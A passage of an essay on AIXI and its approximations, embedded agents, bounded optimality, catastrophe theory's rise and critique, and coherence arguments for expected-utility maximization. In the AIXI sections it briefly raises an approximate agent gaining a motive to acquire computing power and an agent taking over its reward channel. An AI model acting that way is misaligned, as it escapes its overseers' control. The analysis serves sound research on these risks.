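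Sterkenburg points out that for any computable prediction method, one can design a universal machine and choose finite bounds that make the method a bounded version of Solomonoff induction. Saying that a system approximates Solomonoff induction therefore tells us almost nothing unless we also specify the machine and the bounds. Sterkenburg also sees little value in the advice to approximate the ideal. In the theory, the reason to use Solomonoff induction is its universality, which every computable approximation loses, so the advice amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible.

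This is perhaps too harsh when someone has fixed a machine in advance, since running more programs for longer then defines a direction of progress. But we can't determine from that direction alone how well a given approximation predicts, or which of two approximations will do better next year.

### AIXItl and its successors

Hutter proposed a computable version of AIXI almost as soon as AIXI itself. The agent in Hutter (2000), *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, is now called AIXItl. It considers only policies whose programs are at most l bits long and run for at most t steps per turn. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will collect. AIXItl admits a program only if it can find a proof, of limited length, that the program never overestimates this reward. On every turn it runs the admitted programs and takes the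 action with the highest estimate.

Hutter showed that AIXItl is superior to any other agent that keeps within time limit t and length limit l. The comparison favors AIXItl, which itself exceeds the time limit, needing on the order of t × 2^l steps per turn. Even if l is only 1,000 bits, which is too short for most useful software, there are roughly 10^301 programs to run. A computer that ran 10^18 of them every second would take about 10^283 seconds per turn, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. An agent designed to make good use of all that computation might do far better than AIXItl. The comparison also excludes any program whose estimates nobody can prove sound, however well it performs.

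Hutter notes that an algorithm can also approximate AIXI's own choices, with successive outputs that eventually settle on the action AIXI would take. However, one can never be sure that the outputs have settled, and they converge too slowly to be of direct use.

Susumu Katayama tried to improve on AIXItl in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018). The agent describes environments in a language in which every program halts, so its search cannot get stuck on a program that runs forever. A survey, *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), concludes that the method may be stronger than AIXItl but has the same problem with computation time. Because the agent is computable, it still cannot learn some computable patterns.

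In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published an agent called Monte Carlo AIXI that ran on ordinary computers. It replaces both infeasible parts of AIXI's definition. It averages over rules that predict the next bit from a limited number of preceding bits, instead of over all programs, and gives simpler rules more weight. Context tree weighting computes this average exactly and quickly. The agent also samples possible futures instead of examining all of them, and spends more samples on actions that look promising, much as Go programs of the time did. Without being told the rules, the same agent learned to play tic-tac-toe, a poker game with three cards and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze.

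More computing power would not turn Monte Carlo AIXI into AIXI, though it was an advance on a definition that nobody could run. Monte Carlo AIXI predicts from a fixed window of recent bits, and some simple patterns don't fit in any fixed window. For example, suppose an environment outputs a 1 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, with 0s in between. A short program generates this sequence, so AIXI's hypotheses include it. A rule that uses only the last 20 bits can't predict the 1s once the gaps are longer than that, because its input before a 1 is the same twenty 0s as before most of the 0s. A wider window only delays the problem until the gaps outgrow it. With unlimited samples and a fixed window, Monte Carlo AIXI would approach the ideal agent for a much narrower class of environments than AIXI's.

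Later researchers changed other parts of the design. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns to predict its own future actions, so it does not have to plan all of them by search. Other researchers have trained neural networks as approximate universal predictors.

### An agent inside its world

AIXI is also separate from its environment, like someone playing a video game. Any agent that can be built, however much computing power it has, is part of the world it acts on, and that world can alter or destroy it.

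The best-known consequence is the anvil problem. A robot that ran a direct approximation of AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what would happen. It could not represent the possibility that the anvil would stop it from choosing, because in all its hypotheses its choices come from outside the environment. AIXI is also incomputable, so no computable environment can contain it. AIXItl, a bounded version, is computable but has a similar problem. It takes about t × 2^l steps per turn, while the programs it considers take at most t, so for any choice of t and l, none of them can simulate AIXItl step by step.

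Hutter replied that people long believed in a soul separate from the body and mostly got along fine. A critic answered that people avoid injury because it hurts, and that those who feel no pain often seriously injure themselves. Wyeth thinks engineers could supply something like pain by lowering the reward whenever the agent's body is at risk. But Wyeth also traced the disagreement with Hutter to AIXI's definition not specifying how AIXI should behave after a history that includes actions it would not have chosen.

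Suppose engineers tamper with the agent's hardware so that it carries out an action other than the one it selected. Under the obvious extension of the definition, the agent takes the changed action as given and plans from there, without learning anything about its hardware.

Wyeth's alternative agent recomputes what it would have chosen at each past step. If it can also observe what its body did, it can detect when the two differ, and it shifts weight towards hypotheses in which physical interference changes its actions. After some careful and harmless tampering, it will predict that an anvil would corrupt all its later actions, and it will avoid anvils. Wyeth proved that when something interferes with its actions, this agent collects as much expected reward as ordinary AIXI would in an environment whose rules include the interference.

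The proof covers exact AIXI. The conclusion about anvils also requires a very good approximation and engineers who prepare it before giving it powerful tools. Wyeth also mentions a possible side effect. An approximation given more computing power might look back on its earlier mistakes, treat them as corrupted actions and conclude that gaining computing power prevents corruption. Wyeth could not prove whether this would happen. If it did, approximations would have a motive to gain computing power. AIXI lacks that motive because it never falls short of its own policy in this way.

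Wyeth expects small modifications of AIXI to deal with most problems of this kind, and points out that no major approach to machine learning has a theoretical solution to them either. This is a good reason to keep studying AIXI, but it is less helpful for predicting how a trained robot will treat its own hardware, because the robot may have learned to protect itself in a quite different way.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues replace the outside agent with one that has beliefs about whole universes, each containing both the agent and its surroundings. The agent therefore has to predict its own actions as well as its observations, and what it learns about itself can be evidence about other agents. A simplicity prior supports such inferences because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than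 one with two unrelated agents.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much this can matter. In one version, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent that treats the other player's choice as independent of its own will defect, since defecting gets more points whatever the other does. If an embedded agent instead assigns probability q to the other player making the same choice as it does, it expects 3q from cooperating and 5 − 4q from defecting, so it cooperates if q is above 5/7. Against an exact copy of itself, q is 1, so it cooperates. This agent follows evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by the outcomes the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken them.

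Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents converge to an equilibrium in which each acts as well as it can given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. The proof requires each agent's hypotheses to include the true universe, a condition called a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet when agents predict one another, because each must model others that are modeling it. The theory meets it with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the device. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. Wyeth notes that there is no standard choice among reflective oracles, which leaves a family of equally valid agents. Although the embedded theory places agents inside their world, nobody can build the agents it describes.

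Two ideal agents, each with a simplicity prior, can make opposite moves in the same game. Anyone who forecasts what two copies of a real system will do therefore has to argue that the system resembles one of these agents more than the other. Meulemans and colleagues note in favor of their agent that agents based on foundation models (large networks trained on broad data) also predict actions and observations together. The similarity is real, but a system can predict both without treating its own choice as evidence about what its copy will do.

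### Whether nearer means more alike

An agent can move towards AIXI by considering more hypotheses, updating on evidence more exactly or planning further ahead. Improving only one of these may not improve its choices. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result of this sort, the theory of the second best. If an economy cannot meet one condition for an optimum, meeting more of the others can make the outcome worse.

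The same thing can happen to an agent that plans more thoroughly with a faulty model. Suppose that a safe plan is worth 1 and every other plan is worth 0, but that the model has a 1% chance of wrongly rating any given bad plan at 2. An agent that compares the safe plan with one other will choose badly 1% of the time. With 100 others, it will choose badly 63% of the time, and with 1,000, almost always. Examining more plans brings the agent closer to AIXI, which examines every plan, but makes its results much worse. The effect isn't inevitable, since chess programs got stronger by searching deeper even though they scored positions imperfectly. Whether it occurs depends on the model's errors, which theorems about AIXI do not describe.

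Results about Bayesian networks, which represent how a set of variables depend on one another, make it unlikely that even a well-designed agent could stay fairly close to the ideal on every problem. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can handle every case unless many other problems that seem intractable also have fast solutions.

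Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating the probability of one variable, given the observed values of others, is NP-hard if the error must be guaranteed to stay within any fixed margin smaller than 1/2. A margin of 1/2 is trivial to guarantee, because a program that always answers 1/2 is never wrong by more than that.

These are worst-case results, and many of the networks people use in practice are easy. But "approximately Bayesian" is still a stronger assumption than it sounds. If no fast agent can be close to the ideal on every problem, each will be close on some and far off on others, depending on its design and training. Anyone who argues from the ideal needs a reason to think the agent is close to it on the problem in question, such as estimating whether a plan to take over its reward channel would succeed.

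In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a rival ideal called bounded optimality. It is defined for a given computer, class of environments and measure of success. The bounded-optimal program is the one that scores highest on that measure when it runs on that computer, in environments that keep changing while it computes. Such a program may often choose actions that an agent with unlimited computation would reject, because a program that found the better actions would finish too late. A best program always exists, because a finite computer can hold only finitely many programs.

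Finding the best program can be very hard, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a computer k times as fast for some constant k, it does as well as the best program in all sufficiently complex environments. The guarantee is weaker for larger k, and the definition sets no limit on k. For example, the factor of 2^l that makes AIXItl unusable is also a constant when l is fixed.

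Bounded optimality has a clear advantage over AIXI because real agents could achieve it. But bounded optimality implies little about behavior until someone specifies the computer and the environments. AIXI's definition leaves out the agent's hardware and time limits, which makes its theorems very general but also makes it unclear when they apply.

Recent work tries to say more about agents that must economize on computation. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, points out that AIXI's ideal policy ignores the agent's own computation, and that predicting even a simple environment can take a great deal of it. One example uses a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it differs from its right-hand neighbor and 0 if it does not. Finding one cell's value after 1,024 steps by direct simulation takes 524,800 updates. But because 1,024 is a power of two, the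 answer depends only on the starting values of that cell and the cell 1,024 places to its right. A program can go from one to the other in about a thousand moves and compare them. Both programs are short, and AIXI would have no reason to prefer the faster one.

AIXI also has no reason to save the result of a calculation, since its computation is unlimited. An agent with limited computation may be able to complete some tasks only if it has saved earlier results. For example, finding a particular string of 20 bits by testing candidates can take about a million tests, but only about a thousand if the agent already has the first ten bits from earlier work. Such an agent must therefore decide when to write a program, store a table or take notes that will reduce the computation needed for later tasks, and making that decision also takes computation.

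Sunehag measures a system's "grasp" of a task by the performance it can reach at each level of computational work, with a fixed limit on outside help. If one system does better with little computation and another does better with more, neither has the better grasp overall. Two such systems have no obvious order, which is a problem for the idea that agents form a single line leading up to AIXI.

An ideal that ignores limits on time and computation also leaves out differences that matter in practice. A system that succeeds on 10% of its independent attempts needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, while a system that succeeds on 40% needs 5. With unlimited attempts, both are practically certain to succeed. Similarly, a chess player with limited computation may spend months building an endgame table, which lists the result of every position with only a few pieces left, while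 AIXI would gain nothing from having one.

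## How catastrophe theory was applied, criticized and defended

Arguments from AIXI have a precedent in catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that researchers applied in the 1970s to aggression in dogs, prisons, wars and stock markets. The French mathematician René Thom developed it in the 1960s to describe how gradual causes produce sudden effects, as when a beam bends a little more under each added weight and then snaps into another shape. The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman named the theory and developed its best-known applications. Critics accepted Thom's main theorem but disputed whether it was relevant to the subjects Zeeman applied it to.

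### What Thom proved

The theorem concerns systems with two kinds of variables. State variables, such as the shape of the beam, adjust quickly. Control variables, such as the weight on it, change slowly from outside. A potential function V assigns a number to every combination of state and controls, and the state moves in the direction that lowers V until it reaches the bottom of a valley. If the controls change far enough, that valley can disappear, and the state then jumps to another one. In the theory, "catastrophe" means any such jump, harmful or not.

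Thom classified the ways in which these valleys can appear and disappear. If a system has at most four control variables, there are only seven ways, called the "elementary catastrophes", no matter how many state variables it has. With one control variable, the only possibility is the fold, in which a valley merges with a neighboring peak and both vanish. A second control variable adds only the cusp. Bernard Malgrange and John Mather rigorously proved the classification.

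Robbin (2013), in *Thom's Catastrophe Theory and Zeeman's model of the Stock Market*, gives a precise version for two controls. Near any equilibrium, a smooth change of variables turns a generic potential into a fold, a cusp or an ordinary equilibrium that shifts smoothly with the controls. "Generic" roughly means typical. Every potential close enough to a generic one is also generic, and every other potential has generic ones arbitrarily close to it. The exceptions often involve perfect symmetry. If someone squeezes a perfectly straight beam from its ends, with no weight on it, nothing favors buckling up over buckling down, and the resulting pattern is not a fold even though there is only one control. The slightest bend in the beam restores the generic pattern.

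The theorem needs a smooth potential, few controls and generic behavior, and it applies only near an equilibrium. Because the change of variables can stretch and bend the axes, the theorem gives the shape of the behavior but no numerical values. With two controls, a cusp is the most complicated thing that can typically happen, but a given system may not have one.

In *Catastrophe Theory*, a 1976 article for *Scientific American*, Zeeman included the condition that the process minimizes or maximizes some function, but then dropped it by concluding that any process in which a continuously changing force has an abrupt effect "must be described by a catastrophe". Zeeman also argued that four controls are enough for processes in space and time, since space has three dimensions and time has one. This makes time a control variable, but the theory treats controls as constant while the state settles,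 and time is never constant. John Guckenheimer had already raised this problem in 1973.

### How the cusp produces a jump

The cusp has one state variable x, two controls a and b, and the potential V(x) = x⁴/4 − ax²/2 − bx. Its equilibria are the points where the slope of V is zero, so x³ − ax − b = 0. If a is negative, there is one equilibrium for every b, and it rises smoothly as b rises. If a is positive and b is close enough to zero, there are three equilibria, two in valleys of V and one at the peak between them. The boundary between one equilibrium and three is 4a³ = 27b², which plotted against a and b is a curve with a sharp point, or cusp, at the origin. Zeeman called b the normal factor and a the splitting factor, because raising a pushes the two valleys apart.

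Now hold a at 3 and change b slowly.

| b | Valleys | State as b rises from −3 | State as b falls from 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | −2.10 | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| −1 | −1.88 and 1.53 | −1.88 | 1.53 |
| 1 | −1.53 and 1.88 | −1.53 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

As b rises, the left valley gets shallower and moves to the right. When b reaches 2, the equation for the equilibria becomes (x + 1)²(x − 2) = 0, so the left valley and the peak have merged at −1. Any further increase removes both, and the state jumps from −1 to 2. Lowering b slightly does not reverse the jump, because the right valley lasts until b falls to −2, where the state jumps from 1 to −2. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. The state can also return without a jump if someone lowers a below zero, then lowers b, and then raises a again.

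The example assumes that the state stays in its valley until the valley vanishes. At b = 1, V is about −4.06 at the bottom of the right valley and −0.61 at the bottom of the left one, but the peak between them keeps a state on the left from moving to the deeper valley. Some systems follow a different rule. Under Maxwell's convention, the system always takes the deepest valley. This fits water, which, as Zeeman notes, ordinarily boils and condenses at the same temperature and pressure. Under this convention, the state in the example would jump from −1.73 to 1.73 at b = 0, with no hysteresis. Thom's theorem describes only the shape of V, so it cannot determine which rule a given system follows.

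### Diagnosis by symptoms

Zeeman listed five properties of the cusp: two modes of behavior, sudden jumps between them, hysteresis, a middle range that the state never occupies, and divergence, where a tiny difference at the start can send the system into either mode. He advised anyone who saw one of these properties to look for the other four, and to treat a process with more than one as a candidate for a cusp.

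This is a reasonable way to find candidates, but it reverses Thom's theorem, which starts from a potential and derives the forms that jumps can take. Jumps alone don't imply a potential. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 has two modes, jumps suddenly between them and shows hysteresis because somebody designed the switch that way.

In Zeeman's opening example, a dog that is both angry and afraid will either attack or flee, and is least likely to do nothing. Rage and fear are the controls, and the likelihood of each behavior takes the place of the potential. Zeeman proposed that stable states in the dog's brain networks would make it follow the most likely behavior, but called this mechanism hypothetical. He also noted that some brain activity, such as the alpha rhythm, repeats in cycles and never settles. The elementary catastrophes cover only jumps between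 resting states, so Zeeman knew that the theorem could not cover everything the brain does.

### The Gartree disturbances

In *A model for prison disturbances* (1975), Zeeman and colleagues built a cusp model of prison unrest and applied it to the 1972 disturbances at Gartree, an English prison. The economist J. Barkley Rosser describes their measures in a later reappraisal, *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (2003). The researchers measured one control variable, "tension", by adding together sickness, applications to the prison governor and welfare visits. They measured the other, "alienation", by adding punishments and segregation. They then plotted points from these figures and read two cusp surfaces into the scatter.

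If tension acts like b in the worked example and alienation like a, the model's account is plausible. Disorder rises smoothly with tension when alienation is low. When alienation is high, the prison stays calm as tension builds, then disorder breaks out suddenly and ends only when tension has fallen well below the level at which it began.

But the theorem supports this story only if a potential exists, and nobody had derived one. Prisoners and staff react to one another, and there is no obvious quantity that their reactions always lower. The researchers also had to assume that two controls were enough. Staffing, or news of a riot elsewhere, might matter just as much, and a third or fourth control would allow more complicated catastrophes than the cusp. Nobody could check that the potential was generic either, though this is the mildest assumption because nearly all potentials are generic.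 The researchers also assumed the delay before each jump.

The measures also had problems. Adding cases of sickness to welfare visits gives each the same weight, so an outbreak of flu would count as tension. Staff also punish and segregate prisoners after a disturbance, so the figure for alienation may partly reflect the disorder it is supposed to explain. Rosser, who defends much of catastrophe theory, finds most of the criticism of this study valid.

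### Fundamentalists and chartists

Zeeman's *On the unstable behaviour of stock exchanges* (1974), which economists still cited in 2023, models booms and crashes with two kinds of traders. Fundamentalists buy shares when the price is below what they think the shares are worth and sell when it is above. Chartists buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. The state variable is the rate at which prices change. The normal factor is the fundamentalists' excess demand, meaning how much more they want to buy than to sell, and the splitting factor is the chartists' excess demand. In *Scientific American*, Zeeman used overall excess demand for stock and the share of the market that speculators hold as the two factors instead.

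When speculators hold little of the market, price changes follow demand smoothly. As their share grows, the surface splits into two sheets, one for a rising market and one for a falling market. In the units of the worked example, a rising market with a = 3 lasts until b falls to −2, when x drops from 1 to −2. With a = 1, x drops from 0.58 to −1.15 when b falls to −0.38. A market with more speculators therefore has a worse crash, as Zeeman claimed.

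Zeeman attributed the slow recovery to feedback from prices to the controls. A crash drives speculators out, which lowers a. Cheap shares then attract long-term investors, whose buying raises b while a is still low, so the market recovers without an upward jump. Rising prices bring the speculators back, and the cycle starts again.

The requirement of a potential is easily met here because, with a single state variable, any smooth rule for how x changes, given x and the controls, amounts to moving downhill on some V. The stronger assumption is that such a rule exists, so that the two controls are enough to fix where the rate of price change can settle. If the traders' expectations also vary, there are several state variables, and there is usually no potential. Populations of predators and prey that rise and fall in a repeating cycle have none, because a state that always moves downhill can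 never return to where it was.

Zeeman took the two modes from the everyday terms "bull market" and "bear market", and suggested that the splitting factor "might be related to" the speculators' share. He did not derive the surface from how traders place orders. The model is a plausible hypothesis about crashes, but Thom's theorem barely makes it more probable.

### The critique by Sussmann and Zahler

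The mathematicians Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler led the criticism in 1977 and 1978. Sussmann had already examined the applications to politics, sociology and economics in a 1976 conference paper, *Catastrophe Theory*, which declared a "neo-positivist, Popperian" bias. On that view, a scientific theory has to make claims that observations could refute.

*A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (1978) used a model of war by Isnard and Zeeman as its main example. In Zeeman's version in *Scientific American*, the control variables are the threat a nation faces and the cost of fighting. When both are high, public opinion splits into hawks and doves. The government keeps adjusting its policy to gain support, so a nation can make one concession after another and then suddenly declare war. Support at least gives the model a quantity to maximize, but Zeeman had no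 independent way to measure how it depends on threat, cost and policy.

Sussmann and Zahler objected that such a model does not explain the jump. A sudden change of policy follows, without Thom's theorem, from the assumptions that opinion has two peaks and that policy stays on one of them until it disappears. In their view, the catastrophe only restates that discontinuities exist. They also found the hypotheses of many social science models ambiguous or far-fetched and argued that better and simpler mathematical tools were available.

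They went further and called Thom's theorem inherently uninformative for applications. That criticism is too strong for a system with a known potential, where the theorem can show that a pattern of jumps will survive small errors in the equations. It is much fairer when applied to the social models. If nobody knows how to measure tension, and the theorem allows any smooth stretching of the axes, a great many scatters of data points will be compatible with a cusp.

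A related criticism was that some surface will fit any set of points, so a local fit never confirms the shape of the whole surface. Rosser replies that this argument would rule out statistical tests of every nonlinear model. That is a sound reply to the criticism as a general principle. At Gartree, however, the researchers chose both the measures and the surface, and the theorem gave them no reason to extend the surface beyond their data because it applies only near an equilibrium.

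Several replies appeared quickly, including Berry's *In support of catastrophe theory* (1977) in *Nature*. Others followed in psychology journals, where Terence Oliva and Christel Capdeville complained in 1980 that the critics were discarding the good parts of the theory along with the bad.

Rosser accepts that the need for a potential seriously limits the theory's use in economics. Yves Balasko, who had applied it to general equilibrium (the study of how all markets in an economy clear together), came to agree with the critics because so few economic models have a potential. Hans-Walter Lorenz suggested in 1989 that a weaker condition might be enough, namely a stable Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls as a system approaches equilibrium. Many models have such a function, but according to Rosser nobody can show this in general for purely qualitative models. Thom answered the objection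 about time by embedding the catastrophe in a larger system that includes time. Rosser grants that this can work if the larger system meets a further condition, which is very difficult to check in practice.

### The stock market criticism that aged badly

Zahler and Sussmann called the stock market model "unscientific" because its chartists did not have rational expectations. Traders with rational expectations use all available information and make no systematic mistakes in forecasting prices, whereas chartists expect a trend to continue. In 1977 many economists, especially financial economists, took rational expectations for granted.

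Their confidence did not last. In 1986 Fischer Black suggested in a presidential address to the American Finance Association that "noise traders", who trade on something other than real information, might exist. On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones average fell 22 percent in a day. Models with several kinds of traders have since become common, and many of them support Zeeman's idea that a market's stability depends on the balance between fundamentalists and trend followers.

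The economist E. Roy Weintraub had made a different objection in *Critique and comment. Zeeman's unstable stock exchange* (1983). Chartists buy more when the price rises, so Weintraub concluded that their demand curves must slope upwards, and cited George Stigler's argument that no such curve had ever been found. Rosser answers that a rising price shifts the chartists' whole demand curve outwards, so they want more shares at every price without any single curve having to slope upwards.

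Rosser is right that these were poor reasons to reject the model. But the later evidence supports Zeeman's premise about traders, which came from observing markets, not from Thom's work. Most of the newer models produce crashes from explicit rules for how traders behave, without using catastrophe theory. The objection that nobody had derived the cusp surface from such rules is as strong now as it was in 1977.

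### Applications that lasted

Catastrophe theory applies most cleanly to light. Sunlight makes a bright curve with a sharp point on the surface of a cup of coffee. This curve is a caustic, a line along which reflected rays bunch together. Robbin shows why caustics have cusps, using rays that leave a curve at right angles. For a point on a flat surface, V is the distance from that point to each place on the curve, and a ray reaches the point from every place where the slope of V is zero. The caustic consists of the points where two such places merge. The controls are the point's two coordinates, and the potential V comes from Fermat's principle that light takes the quickest path. Nothing in this application has to settle in a valley of V or jump to another, because the peaks of V also correspond to rays.

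In structural mechanics, the potential is stored energy. Zeeman's example is a beam that buckles upwards when squeezed from the ends. The example goes back to Leonhard Euler's work in the 18th century. Enough weight on top then makes the beam snap downwards. Compression is the splitting factor and weight is the normal factor. According to Rosser, even Sussmann and Zahler accepted uses of this kind, in which physical laws yield a model that engineers can quantify.

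Zeeman's "catastrophe machine", a cardboard disk held by two rubber bands, shows what the theorem adds in such cases. The disk turns smoothly as the free end of one band moves, but swings round suddenly when that end reaches certain positions. Robbin did not have good formulas for the energy in the bands, but that matters surprisingly little, because two candidate formulas give the same pattern of jumps if one can be changed gradually into the other without passing through an exceptional potential.

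Fisheries can meet the conditions too, because biologists can write an equation for how a fish population grows. Suppose a stock of N tonnes grows by 0.4N(1 − N/1000) tonnes a year. Growth peaks at 100 tonnes a year, when the stock is 500 tonnes. If boats take 99 tonnes a year, the stock can settle at 550 tonnes. If they take 101, no equilibrium exists and the stock collapses. This is a fold, with the catch as its only control and a potential that follows from the growth equation.

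Colin Clark analyzed a more elaborate fishery case in 1976. At high prices, heavy fishing depletes the stock so much that the sustainable catch shrinks, and a gradual rise in demand can then cause a sudden change in the catch and the price. In 1986 Carl Walters used a fold model of trout in the Great Lakes to study how to keep catches high without causing a collapse. Rosser cites this work against the common claim that catastrophe theory had no practical use. Among applications in economics, Rosser singles out Tönu Puu and Martin Beckmann's models of regional trade as meeting all the mathematical conditions.

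### Thom's concession and the search for cusps in data

Thom had always been more interested in using the theory to understand forms than to make predictions, and in 1983 he conceded that the main criticism, that it was inadequate in practice, was "in essence well founded". He thought its proper use was to classify analogous situations. The philosopher Alain Boutot argued similarly in *Catastrophe theory and its critics* (1993), granting that the practical results were limited but defending the theory as a philosophy of nature. This kind of defense gives up the claim that a cusp model can forecast a riot or a crash.

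Other researchers tried to make the models testable. From 1978, Loren Cobb developed a statistical version in which random shocks keep moving the state. In the long run, the probability of finding the state at x is proportional to exp(−2V(x)/σ²), where σ measures the size of the shocks. For a = 3, b = 0 and σ² = 2, the state is about nine times as likely to be near the bottom of either valley as near the peak between them. Researchers can therefore estimate a and b from data and check whether a two-humped distribution fits better than a single-humped one.

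Such a fit tests only part of the theory. The formula does not include hysteresis, since at b = 1 it makes the right hump about 30 times as high as the left one whichever valley the state started in. Two humps also don't show that people jump between them, because data that mix two different groups of people can have two humps even if nobody ever jumps.

In 1986, Fischer and Jammernegg published one of the few applications in economics, a study of American inflation from 1957 to 1983. They placed the point of the cusp where unemployment and expected inflation were both about 7 percent. In their account, the economy jumped to high inflation in 1973–74, came back down, jumped again at the end of 1977 and returned gradually after 1980 by a path around the point. GEMCAT, another method for fitting cusps, appeared in 1987. Stephen Guastello, who favors catastrophe models in psychology, criticized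 the method for having so many adjustable parameters that it could find cusps where none exist.

Rosser sees no reason in principle why cusps should be harder to test than other nonlinear models, and was surprised in 2003 that economists had tested so few. But Cernevicius (2022) reviewed published applications in a student thesis at the University of Groningen, *Stochastic Catastrophe Theory Applications in the Social Sciences*, and concluded that fitting these models to social data remains "a difficult, niche case".

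## Whether arguments from ideal agents repeat catastrophe theory's faults

Critics of catastrophe theory found four main faults in its social applications. Researchers assumed a potential that nobody had derived, used models that could fit almost any data, chose their variables without justification, and relied on a theorem that could not predict the size or timing of changes. Arguments from ideal agents have some version of each fault. But AI researchers can cite a training process that pushes systems towards higher reward, while no comparable process acted on the prisons that catastrophe theorists modelled.

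### The assumed maximum

Thom's theorem requires a system that moves downhill on a potential, and theorems about AIXI require an agent that maximizes expected reward or utility. Nobody had a general reason to think that a prison has a potential, but there is a general argument for expecting advanced AI to maximize. Stephen Omohundro sketched this "coherence argument" in 2008, and Yudkowsky developed it. Adam Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) sets out the argument premise by premise and concludes that it fails.

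An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If only money matters, a bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails is worth £3. The argument uses a mathematical result called a representation theorem. An agent behaves as if it maximizes expected utility when its preferences between prospects (outcomes with a probability for each) satisfy four axioms:

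- Completeness: the agent can compare any two prospects, preferring one or being indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will swap B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, and keep B when C is likely enough.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting some third prospect instead.

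An agent that breaks an axiom may accept a series of trades that guarantees a loss. Suppose it prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny for each improvement. After three trades it has its apple back and three pennies fewer. No utility function fits these preferences, because an agent whose utility rises with every trade cannot return to its starting point. A repeating cycle of predators and prey has no potential for the same reason.

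A further premise of the coherence argument is that developers and competition will remove any weakness that exposes capable systems to sure losses. The conclusion is that these systems will satisfy the axioms and behave like maximizers.

Bales finds a gap in the argument for the continuity axiom, since nobody has devised a series of trades that guarantees a loss to an agent that violates it. The nearest attempt involves an agent that will not accept any risk of a terrible outcome. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk, and the same amount to avoid a risk of 0.01% or far less. The agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so this isn't a guaranteed loss, though it looks strange. One can drop continuity and use a weaker mathematical model, or keep it as a simplifying assumption.

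Some researchers would violate the axioms on purpose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, a December 2025 paper, points out that people usually weigh several competing goals. If one option is better for the first goal and another is better for the second, a person may be unable to rank the two options, which violates completeness. Non-Archimedean utilities let one good outweigh any amount of another, which violates continuity.

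Bales also doubts that capable systems will always avoid exploitation. Companies face intense competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences are cyclic, like the fruit trader's. An exploiter would have to know about the cycle and control the goods. Such a person could often lie or make threats instead, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against either. The effort spent removing every inconsistency could also have made the system better at something else, and exact maximization over a detailed model of the world is computationally intractable.

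The argument survives in a weaker form. Bales accepts that pressure to avoid exploitation probably moves systems closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in situations they meet often or where someone is likely to exploit them. No one could offer as much support for assuming a potential at Gartree, but one still has to argue that theorems about exact maximizers hold for approximate ones.

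### A utility function for any behavior

Even a proof that advanced AI will maximize expected utility would not, without further assumptions, predict anything it does. Take any policy π, sensible or not, and give each history this utility:

```
U = Σ  2^(−t) × [the action at step t is the one π chooses]
    t
```

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Whatever the environment does, an agent that follows π gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which sums to 1, the highest possible value. Every policy is therefore optimal for some utility function over histories. This function also meets the continuity condition that Wyeth and Hutter (2025) use when they extend AIXI to goals other than reward.

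Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point against the coherence argument in 2018. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, by Katja Grace, illustrates it with a creature that just twitches on the ground but still maximizes a utility function that gives 1 for doing whatever it in fact does. Bales similarly makes the fruit trader's choices consistent by supposing that it wants a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3. Such preferences are less artificial than they sound. AI Impacts compares the trades to buying airline tickets. A traveler who flies out and back ends up at home with less money, but nobody thinks the airline has exploited an inconsistency, because the traveler wanted the trip.

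In catastrophe theory, a system with only one state variable always has a potential, because a point on a line cannot go round in a circle. Similarly, an agent's history only gets longer, so the agent cannot return to an earlier one, and a suitable utility function always exists.

A restriction on the utility function gives the claim some content. Suppose that utility depends only on what the agent holds, and that more money is always better. If the fruit trader starts with 100 pennies, its trades require

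```
u(apple, 100) < u(banana, 99) < u(carrot, 98) < u(apple, 97)
```

But an apple and 100 pennies must be better than an apple and 97, so no such function exists. Observing these trades therefore refutes the hypothesis, which was impossible when utility could depend on the whole history.

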